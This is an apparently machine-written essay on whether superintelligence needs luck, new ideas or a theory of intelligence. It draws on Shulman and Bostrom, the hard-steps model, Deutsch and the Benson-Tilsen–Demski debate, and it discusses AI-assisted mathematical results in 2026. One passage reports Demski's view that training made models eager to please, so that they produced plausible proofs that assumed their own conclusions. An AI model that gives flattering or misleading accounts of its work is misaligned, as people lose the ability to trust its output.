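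Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

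Even if Hard Intelligence is true, selection must have guided most of evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that up to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. DNA has four letters, so 10^40 random guesses would be about enough to find one particular sequence of 66 letters. Guessing on 10^1000 such planets would extend this only to about 1,700 letters, and the human genome has around three billion. This isn't an estimate of the odds of evolving intelligence, because many different genomes would do. The disagreement is over whether evolution needed a step that only luck could provide. A step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 is about as unlikely as guessing 3,300 bits correctly with no feedback.

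### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Suppose that Hard Intelligence is true, and intelligence evolves on very few of the planets that have life. On those few, everyone who investigates will find that intelligence evolved on their planet, just as they would if intelligence were common. This observation selection effect is like interviewing only lottery winners and finding that every ticket won.

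The effect depends on the size of the universe. If there were only 10^24 planets, Hard Intelligence would almost certainly leave no observers anywhere, so our existence would count heavily against it. In an infinite universe, or one vastly larger than the part telescopes can see, a few observers would evolve even at odds of 1 in 10^1000 per planet.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in that case. Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life, and that intelligence evolves on 100 of them if it's easy and on one if it's hard. Each planet where it evolves has the same number of observers, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

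Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class. If the class is "evolved intelligent beings", all its members find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so this finding leaves the odds even.

Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. There are 100 times as many observers if intelligence is easy, so the odds become 100 to 1, and the probability that it's easy rises from 50 to 99 percent.

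With Shulman and Bostrom's hypotheses, the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds against Hard Intelligence by 10^1000. If all the biological evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, the final odds would still be 10^976 to 1 against it. Many people would distrust the assumption for this reason, since it settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026).

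The self-sampling assumption also has a weakness, because its answer can depend on the reference class. If mice count as observers, almost all observers under Hard Intelligence live on planets without people, so finding oneself human becomes evidence that intelligence is easy. Brewer and colleagues propose a third method, which multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of being that person rather than any other observer. A larger population raises the first chance and lowers the second, so the method doesn't automatically favor crowded universes.

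None of these methods has won general agreement. Anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption hardly needs the fossil record, so that evidence matters most to people who reject the assumption. They can still learn from facts that our existence doesn't guarantee. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it evolves either on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them. Our existence doesn't depend on echolocation, so finding it in bats favours the second possibility by 100 to 1.

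### Intelligence in birds and octopuses

The same reasoning applies to clever animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses now solve puzzles, unscrew jar lids and carry shells to use as shields. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

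Birds were harder to interpret, because they might have inherited the basis of their intelligence from an ancestor they share with mammals, which lived about 320 million years ago. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long argument over this. Birds have no neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain that handles reasoning. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found similar circuits in a region of the bird brain, and concluded that birds and mammals had both inherited them from their shared ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that this region and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately.

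In February 2025, *Science* published studies that combined the two approaches by examining gene activity in individual cells of developing brains. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (2025), compared chicks, geckos and mice. The mature circuits did equivalent jobs, but their neurons formed at different times and in different regions. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. A second team found that birds and mammals build similar circuits from different cell types.

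This is good evidence that evolution reached similar brain circuits by more than one route, but the routes weren't fully independent. A third study identified DNA sequences that humans, mice and chickens share and that help control how these regions grow. The neurons that quieten other neurons also seem to come from a common ancestor. In addition, the comparison of chicks, geckos and mice traced sensory circuits, and a brain needs more than those to plan or reason.

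Shulman and Bostrom point out that a lucky ingredient could lie further back, in a common ancestor. Eyes evolved many times, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Neurons may have been similarly lucky. No animal apart from humans has reached human-level intelligence. Crow or octopus brains might rely on methods that don't scale up, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other work. Humans may also have prevented human-level intelligence from evolving again by occupying the niche first and wiping out their closest relatives.

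Barton and Barrett (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. They argue that psychologists start with human abilities, look for them in other species and have no agreed test for whether an animal really plans or imagines. They also argue that thinking is inseparable from the particular body and senses it serves. If so, crows and octopuses haven't arrived at the same target as humans. But this weakens the idea of a single target called intelligence more than the observation that very different lineages became good at learning and solving problems. The evidence still makes it unlikely that getting from simple nervous systems to a crow's abilities required extraordinary luck. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of neurons or the step from a crow's abilities to a human's.

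### Hard steps

The timing of evolution offers evidence about that last stretch, but some of it favours the view that intelligence is rare. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. He saw no reason for the evolution of intelligence to take about as long as the Sun lasts. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took far longer than any star lasts, the few successes would still have to happen within a star's lifetime, and many would come late. Carter preferred the second explanation.

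In his model, the route to humans includes a few hard steps, each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequences with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. In the successful cases, even a lock that would normally take a million years opens after about 0.2 or 0.3 hours. Anyone who needed longer failed, so the hard locks all seem about equally hard.

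Hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced. On planets that complete all n steps within a habitable period T, the average time of the mth step is

mT/(n + 1)

If Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and there are four hard steps, the steps occur on average after 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years. Humans appeared after about 4.5 billion years.

The model also limits the number of steps. If all n steps are complete by the end of the period, the chance that they were complete by some earlier fraction f of it is f^n. Humans arrived with roughly a fifth of the time left, so f is about 0.8. For seven steps the chance of being that early is 21 percent, and for 100 steps it's about one in five billion. So if the model is right, our ancestors can't have needed hundreds of extremely unlikely steps.

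We can infer almost nothing about how hard each step was from its timing, which is a problem for the evolutionary argument. A single step with odds of 1 in 10^1000 would leave much the same record as one with odds of 1 in 100. The model is more useful for estimating when the lucky steps might have happened. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. That is only about a thousandth of Earth's habitable period, so it's unlikely to contain more than one hard step.

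### Whether there were any hard steps

Mills and colleagues doubt that Carter's explanation is necessary. They list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have arisen only once, but that may not mean it was improbable. Earlier or later versions may have died out without leaving a trace, or the first may have taken all the available resources or changed the environment so much that another could not arise.

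One example concerns the ancestors of plants, which gained the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists widely regarded this as a unique event until they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same thing with different bacteria, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three species of this kind of amoeba are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about them.

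Mills and colleagues also offer a reason why humans appeared so late. People need at least about 53 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9 percent of Earth's history. This explains why humans couldn't have appeared much earlier, but it doesn't show that humanlike beings were likely to evolve once there was enough oxygen. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

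Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts these delays and builds them into the model. If D is the total time during which the planet wasn't ready for the next step, the last step comes on average at

(nT + D)/(n + 1)

With a delay of 1.5 billion years, the best fit for Earth falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's leading candidates are photosynthesis and complex cells. He adds the combination of traits that sets humans apart, because he sees no reason why a technological species couldn't have arisen at any time in the past 500 million years. He proposes testing for hard steps by looking for planets with life and oxygen-rich air, which should be extremely rare if photosynthesis was a hard step and common if there are no hard steps. Oxygen together with methane would be strong evidence of life, but lifeless chemistry can produce some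 oxygen on its own.

Most of these steps have little to do with AI. Scientists disagree about how easily life begins. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025) argues that it starts quickly on planets like Earth, while Brewer and colleagues conclude that life could still be rare even though it started early here. AI companies don't need to settle this question, because they already have electricity and computer chips.

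A hard step in the development of thought would matter far more. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evolution faced two great barriers, the genetic code and symbolic language. In each case, a code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two have to develop together. This is a conjecture supported by a mathematical model. Even if it's correct about language, developers can train models on text people have already written, so they don't have to invent language from nothing. They would face a bigger obstacle if the hard step was some way of learning that brains have and nobody has identified.

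### What it would cost to run evolution again

There is a second version of the argument, in which engineers copy the process as well as the result. They would run an evolutionary search on computers, as AutoML-Zero did for tiny learning programs, but on a scale that could produce a mind. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing this would take by counting the neurons that evolution had available to test:

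1. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24.
2. Allowing ten times as many for all other animals gives 10^25 neurons alive at any moment.
3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Fitting a billion years into a one-year run means simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times normal speed, which is equivalent to 10^34 neurons in real time.
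4. Simulating one neuron in real time takes anywhere from about one operation per second, in models that lump many neurons together, to about 10^10 in very detailed ones.

Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second for a year. Shulman and Bostrom state the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but even the least computationally demanding neuron model they describe gives a total of at least 10^34.

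The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^31 would take about a century and reaching 10^44 nearly 190 years. Effective compute for AI has recently grown much faster than that, but partly because of better training methods, which don't reduce the computation needed to simulate a neuron.

Engineers might need far less than evolution did, because natural selection is a wasteful way to search for intelligence. It selects for reproductive success, so a cleverer animal may lose out if its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations also occur again and again. Engineers could select directly for reasoning, set tests of steadily increasing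 difficulty and judge a candidate without simulating its whole life. Gradient descent also uses much more information than natural selection, because it gets feedback on every weight.

Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 25 orders of magnitude would bring even the highest estimate down to 10^19 operations per second, or about a thousand supercomputers of their day. Saving 5 would still leave the lowest estimate at ten billion of those supercomputers. The computation needed could also be greater, because the calculation leaves out the simulated world the creatures would live in. And if Hard Intelligence is true, a single run would almost certainly fail, however faithfully it copied life on Earth. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

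### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that few people would build AI this way even if they could. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he objects to a picture of the future in which an automated search designs an intelligent algorithm from scratch, the algorithm then runs without further help from the search, and the programmers have no idea how it works. He prefers to compare evolution to the programmers, the genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult mind to the trained model.

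Engineers developed flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding generations of random machines. Byrnes expects AI developers to work in a similar way, partly because automated search is poorly suited to inventing learning algorithms. Search works well for algorithms that need little compute to run and are too complicated for people to write, such as the rules for recognising a truck in a photograph. A learning algorithm rests on fairly simple principles, but one trial could take weeks or months, so a search would get too little feedback to invent one. An algorithm found by blind search would probably also run much more slowly than one written by people, who can match each part of a program to the hardware.

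Byrnes concedes that the comparison with evolution might hold in one case, where gradient descent produces a model that already knows a great deal and can keep extending its knowledge with its weights fixed. He thought GPT-3 had part of this ability but expected later versions to need further training to go on learning. This case looks less far-fetched now that AI agents can work through long, unfamiliar tasks without their weights changing, using abilities that came from gradient descent rather than hand-written rules. It is still unclear whether they could go on learning this way for years, as people do.

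If Byrnes is right, we can't use the resources needed to re-run evolution to estimate those needed to build AI, and success would be less accidental than it was for evolution. The builders would understand their learning algorithm, though perhaps not everything it had learned. The more general argument from evolution would survive in a weaker form. Byrnes notes that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex alone has over 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't specify much of what an adult knows. Engineers would need to find only the compact part that does the learning. But a compact design can still be very hard to find, as the game with the 100-bit string showed. We know from evolution that such a learning algorithm exists, but how soon people could find one by ordinary research depends on how many of its principles they already know.

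## Whether new ideas or a theory of intelligence are needed first

Some researchers think people know hardly any of the principles behind intelligence. If they are right, training ever larger models by methods nobody fully understands is unlikely to produce superintelligence, however much compute is used. The stricter version of this view is that someone has to work out a theory of intelligence first. A looser version is that researchers still lack several important ideas, which they might find with or without a full theory.

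### Deutsch's argument

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, made a well-known case for theory in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He has no doubt that artificial general intelligence is possible, because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to simulate any physical object, including a brain, given enough time and memory. What programmers lack, in his view, is a philosophical understanding of what minds do. His argument has roughly three premises, of which he leaves the last mostly unstated:

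1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. Nobody can specify that ability without a theory of how it works.
3. Nobody can build a program to do something they can't specify, except by absurd luck.

Deutsch argues that nobody will build a general intelligence before they have a theory of it. He says that expecting to build one without the theory is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough", as quoted by a blogger who discussed his full essay in *Aeon Magazine* (2014).

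In *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin summarises a talk by Deutsch as holding that progress in AI isn't progress in AGI. If so, developers could improve their models for decades without getting anywhere near general intelligence, just as adding floors to a skyscraper brings it no closer to flying.

### What a programmer has to specify

The first premise seems reasonable as part of a definition, because a superintelligence would have to do science, and much of science consists of explaining things. But Deutsch asks for more than that in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), where he describes an AGI as a person who chooses their own goals and might give up a game of chess halfway through to invent a better game. A machine could plausibly outdo every living scientist without being able to choose its own goals.

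He supports the second premise with an example quoted in the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*. Suppose a customer wants a program that can explain dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. The customer can't specify the program by listing the explanations it may produce, because then none of them would be new.

But people can specify an answer without knowing it. A programmer can ask for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 without knowing that they are 83 and 97, because a program can check any pair by multiplying the numbers. The contributor made a similar point about dark matter: a program could generate hypotheses at random and test them against the data. Another replied that this would take far too long. That's true, but it only shows that the search is inefficient, and Deutsch needed to show that nobody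 could say what to search for.

His argument is stronger for explanations that are hard to check. Many theories can fit the same observations, and nobody has written down a rule that picks out the good ones. Deutsch goes further and says that a thinker's objectives change during the search, so no fixed test could guide it. The second premise therefore looks false for tasks with a reliable check, such as proving a theorem, and more plausible for tasks where judging the answer is most of the work.

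People can often recognise a good explanation even though they can't define one, and AI companies already use human ratings in training. Deutsch considered a similar idea, a huge online project in which an AI practises conversation with human judges until it becomes general. He objected that the project assumes a program gets closer to being a person the longer it keeps a judge in doubt. He saw no reason to expect that, and his case depends partly on the assumption being false.

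### Evolution as a counterexample

People evolved through natural selection, which required no theory or specification of intelligence. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion raised this against Deutsch, and added that an evolutionary search needs only some information about which candidates are better, not a test that can recognise intelligence with certainty.

In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Naval (2024), Deutsch said that evolution improves things only in small steps, each of which has to leave a living organism, while explanations can skip the intermediate steps. An aircraft designer can propose a completely different tail in one sentence, but making the same change bit by bit would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that don't fly. Evolution also couldn't produce a system for deflecting asteroids, because they strike millions of years apart and exert no selection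 pressure in between.

Deutsch thinks creativity evolved because it helped people copy each other, not because inventive people had more children. He argues that if inventiveness had been the advantage, inventions would have accumulated quickly, but our ancestors went through hundreds of thousands of years with almost no progress. To learn how to light a fire from someone else, a person has to guess what each action is for, and guessing explanations is the same ability that later made science possible. Early societies used this ability to pass on their customs and punished anyone who tried to change them.

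If Deutsch is right, the counterexample becomes stronger, because evolution produced creativity while selecting for better copying, and each small improvement in copying was useful. Language models also learn by copying people, since pretraining rewards them for predicting what someone wrote. Deutsch would probably reply that they copy without understanding, as he says apes do, and that this kind of copying never achieves much. In 2019 he wrote that no AI could imitate new and complex behaviour in the human way. But his own account suggests that pressure to imitate can sometimes produce understanding.

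He doesn't claim that evolving an AGI inside a computer would be impossible, either. His main objection is that the experiment would be the most immoral in history if it worked, because of the suffering along the way. That leaves a much weaker form of the third premise, in which builders who can't specify what they want need a search that rewards partial success, but don't need absurd luck.

Deutsch also thinks the missing theory could be short. He argues that humans have the ability and apes don't, so the instructions for it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, and perhaps "just a single idea" is missing. A LessWrong contributor pointed out that chimpanzees may already have most of what intelligence requires. If it needs four components and chimpanzees have three, the human genome had to add only one, but an engineer starting from nothing would need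 all four.

### Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

Engineers and doctors have often succeeded without a theory. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. Surgeons took up ether as an anaesthetic in 1846, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Flight is Deutsch's own comparison, yet the Wright brothers flew in 1903 without a good theory of lift. Two years earlier they had built a small wind tunnel, tried around 200 model wings in it and measured which ones did best.

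Lasers and atomic bombs needed theory first. In ordinary matter, more atoms are ready to absorb light than to amplify it. A laser works only if its maker reverses that balance, and someone trying to make a better lamp had no reason to attempt it. Albert Einstein described the underlying process in 1917, and Theodore Maiman built the first working laser in 1960.

An atomic bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. Let k be the average number of further splits that each one causes. If k is below 1, a single split leads on average to a total of

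1/(1 - k)

splits, and the reaction dies out. That makes 10 splits when k is 0.9 and 100 when it's 0.99. Above 1, the reaction can keep growing. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they counted neutrons as they added layers of uranium and graphite, and could tell from the counts how close they were. Anyone without a neutron counter would have seen a heap of bricks that did nothing.

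The main difference between the two groups is whether a poor version does a little of the job. A wasteful steam engine still pumps some water and a bad wing still gives some lift, so people could compare versions and keep the better one. But making a lamp brighter doesn't bring it closer to being a laser. Fermi's team could measure its progress, but only because it knew from theory what to count.

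Language models have so far improved gradually, as steam engines did. GPT-3 was bad at many things that later models do well, and developers have plenty of test scores to measure the improvement. The skyscraper comparison fails here, because making a building taller doesn't make it any better at flying. But a technology can improve steadily for years and still be the wrong one for a much harder job.

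### Benson-Tilsen's case for missing ideas

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (July 2025), AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated whether current AI methods might improve with scale but still fall short without new ideas. Benson-Tilsen compared these methods to horses. Eight horses can pull a heavier carriage than one, he argued, but it doesn't follow that enough horses could tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but only because people invented other technologies.

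His argument asks for less than Deutsch's does:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A piece of silicon doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. There is no strong evidence that people have already found most of them.

People should be very unsure when general intelligence will arrive and spread their estimates over a long period. Benson-Tilsen estimated a less than 4 percent chance that the leading companies' current approach would produce it by 2030.

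He thinks evolution found the ideas through a much richer search than AI developers use. A genetic change that subtly improves how a mind develops over 20 years can spread if the resulting adults have more children. Training mostly rewards success at short, similar, easily graded tasks, and researchers mostly choose between methods by comparing small runs. He expects a search like this to find the easy improvements and miss whatever takes years to pay off. In that case developers would be unable to tell how close they were, like someone watching Fermi's pile without a neutron counter.

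Benson-Tilsen also doesn't expect models to absorb the missing ideas from what people have written. Mathematicians publish finished proofs and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed thoughts, so a model trained on the proofs gets very little information about how people found them. He says that when a model does something impressive, people are right to conclude that it's more intelligent than they expected, but they should also conclude that the task needed less intelligence than they had thought.

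### Demski's reply

Demski accepted that piles of steel aren't bridges, but pointed out that a bridge becomes much more likely where people are trying to build one. He also thought that AI developers had already shown they could come up with new methods when the old ones ran short. He gave two examples, and argued that each had raised the limit on what training could achieve:

- Pretraining alone can at best reach the quality of the text that people produce in large amounts.
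- From 2022, companies also trained their chatbots on human ratings. This raises the limit to what people can recognise as good, even if they couldn't have written it.
- From 2024, they trained models to reason at length about problems whose answers a computer can check. The limit then becomes whatever developers can test, which may be far beyond human ability.

Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole, arguing that every fix would expose another weakness, so developers would need a systematic understanding of intelligence to deal with them all. Demski answered that people working on capabilities can keep fixing weaknesses until none are left, because they get unlimited retries, which people working on safety may not have.

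AI tools may also help researchers with this work. Demski thinks long delays between having an idea and implementing it have held back AI research. A professor's vision of how a mind works might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If AI tools cut that to a few weeks, researchers could try all the existing ideas that no one has tested.

Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI would speed up the relevant research, but thought it unlikely to speed it up by much more than a factor of two. He has in mind the kind of idea that takes a long struggle to reach and that most people never have. Demski doubted that AI needs ideas of that kind.

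A rough calculation shows how much depends on the number of missing ideas. Demski noted that the big changes of method had been arriving about once every two years. Suppose that useful ideas keep arriving at random at some average rate, and that λ is the number expected over five years. The chance that exactly j arrive is then

e^(-λ) × λ^j / j!

Adding up these chances gives the probability that enough ideas arrive in time. The first column of results uses Demski's rate, and the second doubles it to reflect about as much help from AI as Benson-Tilsen thought likely.

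| Ideas still missing | One every two years | One a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 71% | 96% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 3% |

In an interview published by CMSWire, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that known techniques still had plenty of room to improve but that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. On these assumptions, one or two breakthroughs would probably arrive within five years, but ten almost certainly wouldn't. Benson-Tilsen would reject the starting rate of new ideas because he doesn't regard the changes of 2022 and 2024 as the right kind of idea.

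Few of these people expect size alone to be enough. Demski wrote that if nothing changed by July 2030 except that training runs became 568 times as large, he wouldn't put the chance of superintelligence above 10 percent. By the end of the exchange, he had lowered his overall estimate for an AI-driven explosion in capabilities before 2030 from about 50 percent to about 30. In a conversation at the World Science Festival, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed why the field is quietly abandoning the idea that developers can "just scale it". They mostly disagree about how hard the remaining ideas are and whether ordinary research at AI companies will find them.

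### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Both men agreed in 2025 that language models did badly at new and creative work. Demski's example was that they couldn't reliably prove new theorems. Their proofs looked plausible but contained a basic error, usually that they assumed what they were meant to prove. Newer models only made the error harder to spot. He suspected that training had made the models too eager to give people the answer they asked for.

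That example is now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge directed much of the work, starting the search in an easier area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

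People seem to have done less of the work on another famous problem. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n true-or-false variables, grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

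In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Many experts had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model can't have just repeated their view. It's unclear from the term "AI-generated" how much OpenAI's staff steered the work.

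People still chose the problems the models worked on. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, notes that humans gave OpenAI's models the problems and the history of earlier work on them. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) likewise says human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

These results fit Demski's account of the limits on training very well, because developers could test the answers and the models went beyond what people had managed. Alpöge released the Riemann proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that, the next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted the proof. The hidden errors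 that Demski complained about can't get past a check like that.

They also count against Benson-Tilsen's claim that nothing in current methods was making models much more creative. A decisive suggestion in a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years would be hard to explain as the recall of textbook answers. But mathematics has unusually clear feedback, so this is weaker evidence about abilities that no quick test can measure.

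### Which of Benson-Tilsen's predictions still stand

Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, complains that sceptics keep moving the goalposts. Within a week of the Riemann proof, a colleague told him that AI still lacked real creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Benson-Tilsen can't fairly face the same charge, because he set his goalposts beforehand. In the dialogue he listed three things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years:

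1. Come up on their own with many new mathematical concepts as interesting as those that human mathematicians invent.
2. Do insightful science on their own.
3. Match the models of the time after training on 300 times less data.

Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains valuable new concepts, because no human has read all of it. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". If it does contain such concepts, people will have to find them. The 3-SAT algorithm nearly meets the condition about science, except that the model didn't choose the problem.

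De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight and understanding. Deutsch might say something similar about explanations. Their point about the purpose of mathematics is good, but it has little bearing on what AI can do. The theorem is true whether or not anyone can follow the argument, and the proof is, if anything, an example of success without understanding.

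According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that a future GPT-8 would be convincing evidence of general intelligence if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. VentureBeat includes a candidate framework for quantum gravity among the AI-assisted results of November 2026. But a candidate framework isn't a solution, and models that work on whatever people assign them haven't met Deutsch's condition about choosing the problem.

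Of Benson-Tilsen's predictions, the one about data is least affected by the new proofs. He later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data, and described the amount he meant as ten times the number of books a well-read person has read by age 40. If a leading model trains on 15 trillion tokens, one three-thousandth of that is 5 billion tokens, or about 37,500 books of 100,000 words each. That is about ten times as many as a person would read at two books a week for 36 years.

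Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge as counterevidence. In it, researchers try to train language models on about as much language as a person encounters. Transformers with modified designs reached the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen took this as confirmation that transformers do much worse with so little data. Demski replied that the teams had small budgets, and that transformers shouldn't have reached even GPT-2's level if they were fundamentally unable to learn as efficiently as people.

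The gap is still very large. The hybrid architecture of Merrill and colleagues roughly halved the text needed to match a transformer's exam score, and reaching even a 300-fold saving would take about eight improvements of that size, each building on the last. A developer may not need such a saving for work that people have written a great deal about or that a computer can check. It would matter most in new fields with little to read and no quick way to test an answer, where a superintelligent scientist would also have to outperform the best people.

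## Claimed proofs that learning from data cannot reach human-level intelligence

Deutsch and Benson-Tilsen both think people could build a general intelligence once they had the right ideas. But some critics argue that no method of learning from data could produce a human-level system in a realistic amount of time. If they are right, guided search would fail just as blind guessing would, and superintelligence would also be out of reach.

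Two older mathematical results often come up in this dispute, and both show less than people claim. People cite the no-free-lunch theorems as evidence that learning must fail and the universal approximation theorem as evidence that it must succeed.

### No free lunch

Suppose a rule takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 0 or 1. There are eight possible combinations of inputs and 2^8 = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the correct output for six of the combinations and has to predict the other two. Four of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, and for each unseen combination, two of the four output 0 and two output 1. If all the rules are equally likely, every prediction method is right half the time on average for the unseen combinations, including one that always answers 0.

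The no-free-lunch theorem for learning has a companion theorem for search, which shows that hill climbing does no better than guessing without repeats when averaged over every possible way of scoring the options. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists both theorems among the limits on AI, along with known exceptions for continuous spaces and for coevolution, in which candidates compete against one another.

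The theorems depend on counting every rule equally, and almost all rules have no pattern to learn. With 20 inputs instead of three, there are about a million (2^20) combinations and 2^1,048,576 rules. Programs of up to a million bits can compute fewer than one in 2^48,575 of them. The rest are essentially random tables, and they dominate the average. Real tasks aren't drawn evenly from all rules. Photographs have edges and sentences have grammar, so a method biased toward such regularities can do far better than chance on them, though it does worse on tasks of no practical interest. Trained networks are measurably biased toward simple functions.

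### What a large enough network can represent

In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a neural network with a single layer between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. With one input, this works because a unit in the layer can act as a soft step, low on one side of some value and high on the other. Subtracting one step from another leaves a bump, and enough narrow bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

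So if intelligent behaviour is a function of this kind, some setting of the weights produces it. But the network may have to be absurdly large. If a function has 100 inputs and the builder divides the range of each into ten, there are 10^100 regions to cover. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who believe human-level AI is impossible, also rightly object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent on limited data will ever reach the right weights.

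The theorem does narrow the dispute, however. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the claim each depends on: that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, impossible for the network to represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Some simple models do fail at representation. For example, a model that predicts each word from a fixed number of earlier words can't add numbers of arbitrary length, however much it is trained. But surprisingly many of the arguments are about learning. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, objects that language models lack a model of the world. A big enough network could presumably represent one, so the question is whether it can learn one from text.

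### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit attempt to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-level intelligence. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, which a program could then reproduce in principle, but they claim that nobody could find that program.

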